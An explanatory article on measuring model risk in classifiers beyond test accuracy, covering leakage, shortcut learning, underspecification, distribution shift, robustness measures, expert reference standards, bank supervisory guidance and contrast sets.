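# Model risk in classifiers: defining and measuring it beyond test accuracy

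## What test accuracy does and does not establish

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It may classify a photograph of a skin lesion as "malignant" or "benign", or a loan application as "approve" or "refuse". To build a modern classifier, developers gather examples labeled with their correct classes, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The developers keep some of the examples out of training as a held-out test set. Test accuracy is the share of the test set that the classifier gets right, and it is usually the first number in a paper or sales brochure.

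A classifier with high test accuracy can still fail when someone changes an input slightly or when inputs come from a new source. Assessors try to measure this remaining risk, called model risk, often by comparing the classifier's decisions with those of experts. Statisticians define "risk" more narrowly, and their definition is the place to start because it specifies what a test score measures.

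### What a good score guarantees

Treat each case as a random pair: an input X and its correct class Y, both from some distribution P. A loss function puts a price on each answer, in the simplest version 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a classifier f is its expected loss over P:

R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)]

With the 0-or-1 loss, R(f) is the classifier's expected error rate on cases drawn from P. Nobody can compute it exactly, but the error rate on the test set estimates it. If the classifier errs on a share p of n test cases, the 95% confidence interval is roughly p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 5% error rate on 1,600 test images, the interval is 5% ± 1.1 percentage points.

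A good test score guarantees that the average error rate on further cases from the same distribution will be close to the measured one. This guarantee covers only the average, so a classifier with 95% accuracy may fail on every member of a group that makes up 5% of the data. It also holds only if the test set is independent of the training data and of the choices the developers made while building the classifier.

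Test sets are not always independent of the training data. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI*, audited a popular public collection of 7,216 brain scans and found that 36% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training data. Six current classifiers scored between 94.5% and 95.6% on the full test set, but between 90.3% and 91.7% on the 773 test images that had no duplicate and no known patient in common with the training data.

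Model selection causes a subtler leak. Developers usually try many settings and keep the one that does best on a second held-out set, the validation set. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports experiments in which validation performance significantly overestimated test performance and was sometimes highest for the wrong settings. One cause was that the validation set had too few examples of rare groups. When it holds only two examples of a group, some model will get both right by luck and be selected.

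Even if the developers avoid all of these problems, the guarantee covers only in-distribution inputs, which come from the same source, in the same way, as the training data. Inputs from a new hospital or a new camera, or inputs that someone has deliberately edited, are out-of-distribution. The change from one kind of data to the other is called a distribution shift. Test accuracy does not establish how a classifier will perform after such a shift, for two reasons.

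### Shortcuts

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious lesion with surgical ink before photographing it. Ink therefore correlates with malignancy in these photographs, and a classifier can score well by detecting ink. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) uses this as an example of a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the classifier is meant to learn. The test photographs come from the same clinics and carry the same ink, so the shortcut works on them too, but it fails at a clinic that photographs lesions before marking them.

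The ink does predict the label under P, so using it lowers R(f), which is the only goal of training. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists less visible sources of the same problem, including scanner artefacts, hospital workflows and demographic imbalances.

A classifier could do well on Asare's brain scans by recognising which dataset an image came from. The collection merges three older datasets. Asare's matching traces 391 of the 400 tumour-free test images to one of them, Br35H, compared with 96 of the 1,200 test images with a tumour. The training images have the same imbalance. A rule that recognised the look of Br35H images and answered "no tumour" for those and "tumour" for the rest would therefore be right about the presence of a tumour on 1,495 of the 1,600 test images, or 93%, without using any sign of a tumour. (The actual task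 has four classes, so the rule would not match the classifiers' full scores.) These counts show that a shortcut was available, but neither they nor the test score alone can show whether any of the six classifiers used it.

### One training procedure, many models

The second reason is that training data rarely determine a single solution, even where nobody can identify a shortcut. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, give the example of photographs in which birds appear in nature and cars appear in cities. A model that recognises shapes and a model that recognises backgrounds will both label these photographs correctly. The two models will disagree about a bird in a street, and the data contain no information about which model the developer wanted. In this situation, called underspecification, one training procedure can return many models that test equally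 well but behave differently on other kinds of data.

Teney and colleagues also define underspecification formally. H is the set of all models that the procedure could return, and H′ is its largest subset whose members all have low error on the training and validation data yet make distinct predictions out of distribution. The degree of underspecification is the ratio of their volumes, vol(H′)/vol(H). This ratio is impractical to compute for a large network, so Teney and colleagues train several models under a penalty that pushes them towards different features, and treat the number that still fit the data as a sign of how underspecified the task is. Underspecification also means that, without further assumptions, a developer cannot tell from in-distribution accuracy which model to pick for a new setting.

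D'Amour and colleagues had already turned the idea into an experiment that anyone with enough computing power can repeat. Their paper dates from November 2020, and the journal version appeared in 2022. The protocol runs as follows:

1. Fix the data, the network design and every training setting.
2. Train the model many times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines things like the network's starting values and the order of the examples.
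3. Check that the resulting models have nearly the same test accuracy.
4. Run all of them on stress tests, meaning data chosen to probe some behaviour that the ordinary test set does not cover, and look at how far the models spread apart.

The random seed is unrelated to skin lesions or birds, so if models that differ only in their seed behave differently on a stress test, the training procedure has left that behaviour to chance.

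In one case study, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy was 75.9%, with a spread of 0.11 percentage points, but a pair of these models gave different answers on 16% of the ImageNet test images. They also gave different answers on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed at odd angles and in odd places. All the models make many more mistakes on ObjectNet, and two different wrong answers count as a disagreement, so the 51% reflects both differences between the models and the difficulty of the photographs.

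A second case study, closer to practice, tested classifiers for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. They performed similarly on the ordinary test set but differently on images from a type of camera that the training data lacked. A hospital with that camera would have received a better or a worse product depending on the random seed used in training. The team also found that the seed affected how well classifiers for skin conditions performed on different skin types, and how strongly language models relied on gender stereotypes.

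Unlike these older models, most current ones are pretrained on a large general dataset and then fine-tuned on the task. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, repeated the seed experiment with this two-stage training. They pretrained 278 small transformers, the network type behind today's language models, on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities. They then fine-tuned each one to compute an angle from four cities, either all in the Americas or all outside them, and tested it on groups of four that mixed the two. The final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the mixed groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

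Scores on held-out examples and pretraining loss, the two numbers a developer would normally check, were not much help in predicting which models would fail on mixed groups. The median model scored 0.89 on held-out examples of the kind used in fine-tuning, and models that never learned to handle mixed groups scored as well as those that did. Of the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss, only 2 were among the 15 best on mixed groups. These results come from tiny networks in an artificial world. It remains largely unknown how much full-size models vary between pretraining runs, since hardly anyone can afford to pretrain such a model hundreds of times.

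### Disagreement at equal accuracy

Equally accurate models can also disagree on in-distribution cases, but their test accuracy limits how often. When two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, so if each has error rate e, they can disagree on at most 2e of cases. For example, two models with 95% accuracy can disagree on at most 10% of cases. In a larger group, the share of cases on which at least two models disagree can be higher, because each extra model can add errors. The limit cannot be calculated for out-of-distribution cases, where e is unknown.

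*Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers* (Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki, 2021) measured how often classifiers with similar performance disagree. The study used AutoGluon, a tool that automatically trains many kinds of model, to build pools of classifiers whose performance differed by less than 5%. Depending on the dataset, the models in a pool disagreed on 10.64% to 28.81% of the validation instances. An instance counted if even one model differed from the rest, so these figures are higher than the rate for a typical pair would be. The datasets were also small numeric tables, and one was a toy problem. Even so, in roughly one to three cases in ten, the decision depended on which of several similarly performing models the developer kept.

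Models with nearly the same accuracy can make conflicting predictions for the same example. This is usually called predictive multiplicity, a term from *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), which measures it by counting the examples that receive conflicting predictions from models almost as good as a chosen baseline. If a person's loan application is one of those examples, the chosen model's accuracy gives them little reason to trust the decision, because another model with nearly the same accuracy would have decided the other way.

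### Whether good models stay good elsewhere

A serious objection to these concerns is that models often keep their ranking on new data even though their accuracy drops. When researchers plot many models' accuracy on the original data against their accuracy on new data, the points often fall close to a rising line, a pattern known as accuracy-on-the-line. If this pattern held everywhere, a developer could pick the model with the best test score and be confident that it would also be the best one for the new hospital.

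*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* reported exceptions in 2022. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues at MIT argued that the line can be a product of averaging. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which new examples each model classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for a fixed-size subset of the new examples that minimizes the correlation between the models' original accuracy and their accuracy on the subset.

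For chest X-rays, the models were trained on four datasets and tested on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across all the new images, the correlation between a model's performance on the original data and its performance on the new data was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on the original data tended to do worse on these images. The largest subset with a clearly negative correlation (−0.3 or lower) varied widely in size between datasets, making up about 6% of the new data in a set of sketches and half of it in a set of online comments.

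A search for subsets without the positive correlation will usually find some, so the checks on this result matter. Salaudeen and colleagues selected the subsets using one group of models and measured the correlations on another. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect was not simply selecting hard or mislabelled cases. In the chest X-rays, the selected subset also had a higher proportion of patients with certain pleural conditions than the full data.

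*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the university's news item by Jarvis, quotes senior researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75 percent of the new data. This claim is somewhat stronger than the correlations support. A correlation of −0.3 means that higher-scoring models tended to do worse on the subset, but it does not show that the top model did worst or how many extra errors it made. One group, vision-language models with no training on the task, did not show this pattern, and its correlations stayed positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues decline to call this robustness, since both datasets may be new to such models, or both may have been in their training data.

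Asare's six classifiers give a plainer example of a ranking that did not hold on new data. On the original test set, no two of them differed significantly. On 1,675 scans from another dataset, after removal of images that duplicated the training data, accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 95.0%, and 12 of the 15 pairwise differences were significant. MedSigLIP-448, which had done best on the validation data, came last, although its builders had pretrained it on medical images. But Asare trained each design only once, with one seed. Given the seed experiments above, it is hard to say how much of the 17-point gap is due to the designs and how much to chance.

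A classifier can still rank patients well at a hospital it was not trained on. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two chest X-ray classifiers on data from one American hospital and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. They measured ranking by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random patient with the finding than to a random patient without it. The first classifier's AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi.

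The failure was in the threshold, the score above which the classifier reports a finding. With the threshold from the first hospital, its sensitivity for edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 0.424 to 0.008 at Stanford, where it caught one of the 121 cases. It still ranked edema patients well above the others, so a local team could fix this by resetting the threshold, if it had local labels and knew to check for the problem.

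A classifier's score depends on the test labels as well as on the model. The score rose in Hanoi even though the classifier had not improved. Chapagai and colleagues attribute the rise to cleaner labels. Five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, while the original labels came from the text of radiology reports.

### Stress tests

If test accuracy can't establish these things, they have to be tested directly. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stress test, including stratified and shifted tests. A stratified test splits the data into groups, for instance by skin type, and compares performance between them. It needs no new inputs, only group labels, but it misses any group without labels. A shifted test runs the classifier on data from another distribution, such as images from a second hospital or artificially blurred copies of the original images. The result is another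 average, which can hide differences between groups, as the MIT work showed.

In a contrastive test, the tester changes one input in a controlled way and checks whether the classifier's output changes when it should and stays the same otherwise. Painting ink next to a harmless mole is one such test, and contrast sets in language research work the same way. Contrastive tests can expose a shortcut without data from a second hospital, but the changed input has no label. The right answer is obvious for the inked mole, but it may not be for a lesion with a slightly more ragged border, in which case the result depends on whom the tester asks for a label.

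## Choosing a definition of model risk

Anyone who wants to put a number on model risk must first decide which inputs count and how heavily, what to compare the classifier's answers with, and how much each kind of error costs. The common definitions differ in these choices but fit one formula:

R(f) = E[cost(f(x), reference(x))], with x drawn from Q

Q is a distribution that gives each input its weight. The reference standard, reference(x), is whatever the assessor compares the classifier's output with, such as one expert's opinion, a panel's majority or a later outcome. The test error rate is the special case in which the training data came from Q, the reference standard is the label that came with the data, and every error counts as 1. Changing Q, the reference standard or how much each error counts can change which of two classifiers looks safer.

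### Which inputs count

For a classifier in use, the obvious Q is the mix of inputs it will receive, which software engineers call the operational profile. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses this profile to define a probability of misclassification per input, weighting each possible input by its chance of arriving next. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 2% of photographs from an old camera and 20% of those from a new one. Its probability of misclassification is 3.8% at a hospital where the new camera takes a tenth of the photographs, and 11% at one where it takes half.

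The operational profile is hard to know. Zhao and colleagues estimate it from existing data, assuming that the data are a random sample of future inputs. They concede that this assumption may not hold, because developers normally balance training data across classes so that the classifier does well on every class. A disease that affects one patient in a hundred may then account for half the examples in the dataset.

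An assessor can also deliberately choose a Q that differs from ordinary use. In a contrastive test, Q consists of counterfactual inputs, each made by editing a real input, called its pivot. Few counterfactual inputs would occur in ordinary use, so the error rate on them does not predict the error rate in use.

### What to compare the answer with

When someone changes an input x into x′, there are three candidates for the "right" answer to x′. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found all three in the literature: the classifier's own answer to x, the correct class of x, and the correct class of x′. They can give opposite verdicts. Take the movie review "I love this movie", which a classifier correctly labels positive, and two edited versions of it:

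| Edited review | New answer | Judged by the classifier's earlier answer | Judged by the original's correct class | Judged by the edited review's correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I like this film" | negative | error | error | error |
| "I hate this movie" | negative | error | error | correct |
| "I hate this movie" | positive | correct | correct | error |

"I like this film" is a label-preserving edit because the correct class stays the same, while "I hate this movie" is a label-changing edit. The three standards agree if the classifier was right about the original and the edit preserves the label. It is safe to assume that changes to a photograph preserve the label if no human can see them, so much of the research on such changes uses no new labels. For label-changing edits, only the last column makes sense.

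Diochnos and colleagues recommend the standard in the last column as the general one. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also uses the correct class of the changed input, but it does not count changes that alter the correct class as adversarial. An assessor who adopted that rule would never record the failure in the bottom row, where the classifier missed the word "hate".

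The classifier's earlier answer is already available as a reference, but using it can make a useless classifier count as perfectly robust. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to every input, so that no change to an input can alter its answer.

Their own method has a milder form of the same problem. They divide the input space into small cells, assume every input in a cell has the same correct class, and estimate the classifier's error rate in each cell. If a cell contains no labelled example, they take a vote among the classifier's answers to random inputs from that cell, assuming the classifier does better than random guessing there. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the vote returns the wrong class and the estimated error rate is zero.

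The correct class of an edited input has to come from somewhere else, and usually that means asking people.

### The SparCAssist definition

In *SparCAssist*, Zhang, Setty and Anand (2022) call a model risky when it is highly accurate on in-distribution data but its behaviour on counterfactual inputs does not match the decisions of domain experts. SparCAssist is a tool for checking text classifiers, and they demonstrate it on movie reviews.

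Computing this over all possible inputs is usually intractable, so they define a local risk around one pivot at a time. The inputs near the pivot form a region S. One boundary, B, runs through S where the classifier's answer changes from positive to negative, and another, B\*, where the experts' answer changes. The classifier and the experts disagree in the region V between the two boundaries. The local risk is the share of S that V takes up, vol(V)/vol(S). If S were a square with sides of 10, and the boundaries were vertical lines 1.5 apart, the local risk would be 15/100, or 15%.

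In principle, an assessor can estimate this ratio by drawing random inputs from S and measuring how often the classifier and the experts disagree. This is difficult with sentences, because words are discrete and there is no way to sample evenly from the space around a sentence. Zhang and colleagues therefore use only counterfactual inputs that flip the classifier's prediction. They expect these inputs to be the most likely to expose risk, because they lie just across the classifier's boundary. The tool looks for them by replacing up to five words in a sentence.

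This shortcut changes Q, so the result no longer estimates the ratio of volumes. Suppose a classifier labels 30 of 1,000 sentences near a positive review as negative, and experts agree with 24 of those labels and disagree with 6. It labels the other 970 positive, but the experts consider 44 of those negative. The local risk is 50/1,000, or 5%. An assessor who looks only at the flips finds 6 disagreements in 30, or 20%, and misses the 44 sentences where the label should have flipped but didn't. A classifier that labels every review positive would produce no flips, so it would receive no score.

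SparCAssist does not collect yes-or-no verdicts either. Zhang and colleagues consider the right boundary too "vague and subjective" for that, so each annotator rates from 1 to 5 how well the classifier's prediction matches their own expectation. If f is the rating and n is the number of counterfactual inputs the annotator rated, the annotator's risk score is

risk = Σ(5 − f)/n

The score runs from 0, if every rating is 5, to 4, if every rating is 1. Suppose an annotator gives five inputs the ratings 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1. These ratings fall short of 5 by 0, 0, 1, 3 and 4, a total of 8, so the score is 8/5 = 1.6.

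Zhang and colleagues pool annotators' scores by weighting each score by the number of counterfactual inputs in that annotator's session. If one annotator scored 1.6 on five inputs and a second scored 0.4 on ten, the pooled risk is (5 × 1.6 + 10 × 0.4)/15 = 0.8. This is the same as averaging all fifteen ratings together, so annotators who rate more inputs have more influence. Pooling also hides the gap between 1.6 and 0.4. One annotator may be stricter, or the two may have seen different inputs, and an assessor would want to know which.

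The score is in rating points, not a proportion. An annotator who rates every prediction 3 produces a score of 2, and so does one who rates half of them 5 and the other half 1. The first annotator may be unsure about the inputs, while in the second case the classifier was plainly wrong half the time. Anyone using the formula should therefore report the distribution of ratings with the score.

The paper is a short tool demonstration and reports no user study, so it contains no evidence that a model with a score of 1.6 causes more trouble in use than one with 0.8. It also does not establish how many counterfactual inputs an assessment needs, which Zhang and colleagues planned to investigate in a user study.

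### Average, tail and worst case

The ratio of volumes is an average, since every input near the pivot counts equally. Someone worried about rare failures might prefer to look only at the worst inputs. Suppose there are 10,000 possible changes to one input, all equally likely, and the classifier gets 50 of them wrong. The same facts then give four different results:

| Definition | What it measures | Result |
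|---|---|---|
| Average | error rate over all changes | 0.5% |
| Tail | error rate over the worst 1% of changes | 50% |
| Tolerance | whether the error rate exceeds 1% | no |
| Worst case | whether any change causes an error | yes |

The worst 1% is 100 changes, which include all 50 errors, so the error rate among them is 50%. In finance, this kind of average over the worst outcomes is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). The worst-case definition also fits the general formula if Q is allowed to depend on the classifier and put all its weight on the most damaging change near each pivot.

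Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, compared such measures on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They allowed changes of at most 8/255 of the full brightness range to each pixel value, too little to alter what a photograph shows, so they could keep the original labels. For the average and tolerance measures, they drew the changes at random. For the worst case, they ran a search algorithm that looks for a change that makes the classifier fail. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the ten training methods they compared:

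| Training method | Unchanged photographs | Average over random changes | Right on at least 99% of random changes | After a search for the worst change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 91.31 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.83 | 84.69 | 82.90 | 50.02 |
| Robey and colleagues' own | 93.82 | 93.77 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

The ordinary classifier is about 91% accurate or about 1% accurate, depending on how one picks the changes. Harmful changes are rare for most photographs, but almost every photograph has one nearby. The choice of measure also decides which method wins. Among all ten methods, ordinary training was best on unchanged photographs, Robey and colleagues' own method was best on both measures with random changes, and DALE was best in the worst case. (DALE trains the classifier on deliberately harmful changes, which cost it almost ten percentage points on unchanged photographs.)

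The worst case is the right measure if someone has a reason to attack the classifier, as spammers and fraudsters do. An attacker needs only one change that works, even if a random change rarely would. Without an attacker, the measure can be much too pessimistic. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) argues that worst-case robustness is easier to justify for a single input than for a whole classifier, which would have to withstand every possible change to every input.

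Diochnos and colleagues showed how demanding that would be in an artificial setting where inputs are random strings of n bits. Changing about 1.17√n bits per string can raise any classifier's error rate from 1% to 50%. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is about 117 bits, or little more than 1%. They note that their theorem does not cover the distributions that produce real images or speech.

Worst-case risk is also harder to measure when the reference standard is a person. A search for the worst case tries many changes to an input, and if the changes are large enough to alter the correct class, somebody has to judge each one. Even with unlimited experts, the search would tend to find inputs that the experts had misjudged, because it selects inputs on which the classifier and the experts disagree, and a mistake by either can cause disagreement. An average is less sensitive to a few bad judgements.

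The average depends on which distribution of changes the assessor chooses. If the assessor picks a convenient one, such as uniform noise, and the real changes look different, the measured risk may be too low. As a compromise, *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes fixing a set of admissible distributions, learning an unfavourable one from data, and reporting the average under that. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for robustness to random changes, includes a simpler check that any assessor can copy, which is to test the same models under uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise. If a model does well under only one of them, its good score depends on an assumption about the noise.

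### Changes that occur by chance

Inputs also change when nobody is editing them. Sensors are noisy, people make measurement errors, and software garbles data. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, define the robustness of a single prediction as the probability that such an accident would leave it unchanged. To estimate this, the assessor

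1. describes the errors that could plausibly affect this particular input, as a probability distribution,
2. draws many altered versions of the input from that distribution, and
3. counts the share for which the classifier gives its original answer.

Most of the work is describing the errors, which takes knowledge of the application. For instance, a thermometer may be less precise at high temperatures, so the error distribution can differ from input to input. When Scher and Trügler changed their assumptions about how errors in different measurements were correlated, the robustness of predictions on a small dataset of iris flowers changed too.

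A popular alternative to Scher and Trügler's definition is the distance from an input to the nearest counterfactual input, meaning the nearest one that gets a different prediction. Scher and Trügler show that this distance can be a misleading measure of how safe a prediction is, because it ignores where the decision boundary lies in other directions. For example, suppose a rule approves a loan only if income and savings both exceed a limit, and the recorded values of both have independent, normally distributed errors. An applicant whose income is one standard deviation above the income limit, and whose savings are far above the savings limit, has a 16% chance that an error will change the decision. An applicant who is one standard deviation above both limits has a 29% chance, even though the nearest counterfactual input is equally far away for both applicants.

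Scher and Trügler also tried their method on a neural network that predicts whether visibility at the airport in Graz, Austria, will be below 10 kilometres. Its inputs are ten weather variables from a dataset that gives ten alternative estimates of the weather at each time, so the size of the likely input errors was known. Many of the predictions had a robustness of nearly 1, and none fell below 0.5, which means that no forecast was more likely than not to change because of input errors.

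The forecasts could still be wrong. The reference standard here is the classifier's own earlier answer, so a wrong forecast that never changes gets a perfect score. Scher and Trügler chose this standard for cases where it is hard to tell whether a prediction is correct. Their example is an insurer that wants to show that its model would still have rejected a customer if the data had been slightly different. The measure works well for that purpose, but it can't replace a comparison with experts or outcomes. It is also practical only for inputs with few features, because the number of samples needed to explore the possible errors grows too fast with the number of features. A photograph with thousands of pixels would have to be simplified first.

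### What an error costs

None of these measures distinguishes a false alarm from a miss. Zhao and colleagues consider it a safety-critical error when a traffic-light classifier mistakes red for green, but only a performance problem when it mistakes green for red. A single disagreement rate adds the two kinds of error together.

Suppose two loan classifiers each disagree with the reference standard on 50 of 1,000 applications. A bad loan that the bank approves costs it $10,000 on average, and a good loan that it refuses costs it $500 in lost interest.

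| Classifier | Wrongly approved | Wrongly refused | Disagreement rate | Cost to the bank | Cost per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 5% | $405,000 | $405 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 5% | $120,000 | $120 |

Classifier A is more than three times as harmful to the bank as classifier B. Applicants might consider B more harmful, because it turns away four times as many people who should have received a loan. An assessor who decides how harmful each type of error is therefore also has to state who is harmed.

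American bank supervisors define model risk by consequences of this kind. The Federal Reserve issued the current guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. SR 26-2 defines model risk as "the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models", which may result from decisions based on a model's output.

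SR 26-2 replaced the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), or SR 11-7, which many older texts on model risk cite. The earlier definition covered any adverse consequence of "incorrect or misused" model outputs, including damage to a bank's reputation, while the new one covers only financial consequences.

Under SR 26-2, complexity, weak assumptions and poor data raise a model's inherent risk. How much that risk matters depends on the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much of the business depends on the output. Greater exposure can make the better classifier the riskier one. In the loan example, B is the better classifier, but it would cost a bank with a million applications $120 million, while A would cost a bank with a thousand applications $405,000.

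The agencies also hold that a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if someone misapplies it. A bank might build an accurate classifier for car loans and then use it on loans to small businesses. This changes Q in the formula, so the old error rate no longer applies. A SparCAssist assessment would miss this kind of risk unless the assessor took the pivots from the new use.

SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to a conventional loan classifier but not to a chatbot that a bank uses to assess applications. For generative and agentic systems, the OCC (2026) published a separate framework for its examiners in November, titled *Super Intelligence*, its new term for artificial intelligence. According to the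 law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), that framework does not set supervisory expectations for banks. It, too, ties risk to consequences, so a simple rule-based program that can initiate payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

### The expert as the reference standard

The bank supervisors' guidance and SparCAssist also differ on the role of experts. The guidance, SR 26-2, recommends comparing a model's outputs with real-world outcomes and, if the model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, using those outcomes to evaluate that judgement too. In SparCAssist, experts check the model, but nobody evaluates their judgement.

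Outcomes are rarely available for counterfactual inputs. If an assessor raises the income on a real loan application to see whether the decision changes, the altered application has no real borrower who could repay or default. Expert judgment is often the only reference standard left, and it can be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues' definition assumes that the experts are right, because it describes their boundary B\* as "optimal". This assumption does little harm for movie reviews, since whether a review is positive depends largely on how competent readers take it. It is harder to justify for skin lesions, which are malignant or benign whatever a dermatologist thinks of the photograph. Zhang and colleagues are also inconsistent about who the experts are. The definition equates domain experts with the tool's users, but elsewhere the user is the model's developer.

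If the experts are wrong about 10% of the inputs near a pivot, a classifier that is right about all the inputs near that pivot has a local risk of 10%, while one that has learned to repeat the experts' mistakes has a local risk of zero.

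## Choosing and writing the changed inputs

To compare a classifier with experts, an assessor needs inputs on which they might differ. These can be real inputs, either taken from a new source or edited by a person or a program. The choice determines Q in the general risk formula. Most research on edited inputs concerns text, and so do most of the examples here.

### Data collected elsewhere

The easiest inputs to defend are real ones from a source the training data did not cover, such as another hospital's scans or another website's reviews. Nobody can object that they are unrealistic, because they have not been edited. Some also come with outcomes, such as biopsy results, so the assessor does not have to rely on expert judgement alone for those inputs.

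The result depends heavily on the source of the changed inputs. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied BERT, a small language model from 2018 that researchers often turn into a classifier, on natural language inference. The task is to decide whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. They trained BERT on a collection of sentence pairs called MNLI. Its accuracy was 80% on SNLI, an older collection of the same kind, but about 52% on HANS, where the two sentences share most of their words whether or not the first implies the second. Guessing would have scored 50% on HANS. An assessor who had tested BERT only on SNLI would have missed how much it relied on shared words.

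Testing a classifier on data from another source rarely shows why it fails, because many things change at once. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, trained BERT on movie reviews. It scored 90.2% on other movie reviews, 85.3% on Yelp reviews and 80.0% on Amazon product reviews. The ten-point drop on Amazon could come from the vocabulary, the length of the reviews or a different way of assigning labels, and the score cannot separate these causes.

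Collecting a second test set by the original procedure does not help much either, because it tends to repeat the original gaps. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from SNLI. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where the premise implies the hypothesis, in the training or test data. A classifier can exploit that gap, and new pairs from similar writers would probably have it too.

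### Contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues propose that experts edit the test inputs by hand. The edited versions of one pivot form a contrast set. Formally, the local decision boundary around a pivot x is the set of all nearby inputs x′ together with their correct classes y′:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

Here d is the distance between two inputs, and ε is the largest distance that still counts as near. A contrast set is any sample from this set, usually one in which y′ differs from the pivot's class. Nobody has a good formula for the distance between two sentences, so in practice the experts decide what counts as a small change.

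The best editors are the people who built the dataset, because they know which abilities they meant it to test. They list these abilities, draw pivots from the test set and edit each pivot to target one ability. In one dataset, for example, the task is to judge whether a sentence about two photographs is true. If the sentence correctly describes two dogs facing each other, an editor might change "two" to "three" or "dogs" to "cats", or replace one of the photographs. Since each edit has a known target, the results also show which of the classifier's abilities are weak.

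The experts should not see any classifier's answers while they edit. Otherwise they would drift towards edits that fool that classifier, and the set would be a poorer test of any other. Gardner and colleagues do allow experts to look at a model's answers to a few trial edits, to decide which abilities are worth the effort of testing.

Contrast sets give two scores. One is accuracy on the edited inputs. The other, contrast consistency, is the share of sets in which the classifier gets every input right, including the pivot. Consistency reveals a classifier that ignores the edits. If there are two classes and each pivot has one label-changing edit, such a classifier gets one input in each pair right, so its accuracy over all the inputs is 50% but its consistency is zero.

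The table gives results in percent for five of the ten datasets the team edited. The models were among the best of 2020 but are far behind today's, so the figures are mainly useful for understanding the test.

| Dataset | Task | Original inputs | Edited inputs | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | sentiment of movie reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
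| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MATRES | which of two events came first | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| NLVR2 | sentences about two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |

Consistency falls as the sets get larger, so a low figure is not enough to show that a model ignored the edits. IMDb has one edit per pivot and NLVR2 has about two. If errors were independent, consistency would be about 79% on IMDb (0.938 × 0.842) and 27% on NLVR2, which is close to the measured values.

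On a grammar task, however, consistency was clearly lower than it would be if errors were independent. A program had to decide which word a phrase belongs to. In "demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks", but in "demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". The program was right on 64.7% of the original phrases and 46.0% of the edited ones, so independent errors would give a consistency of 30%, but the measured consistency was 17.3%. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the program could almost never change its answer in response to the words after "with".

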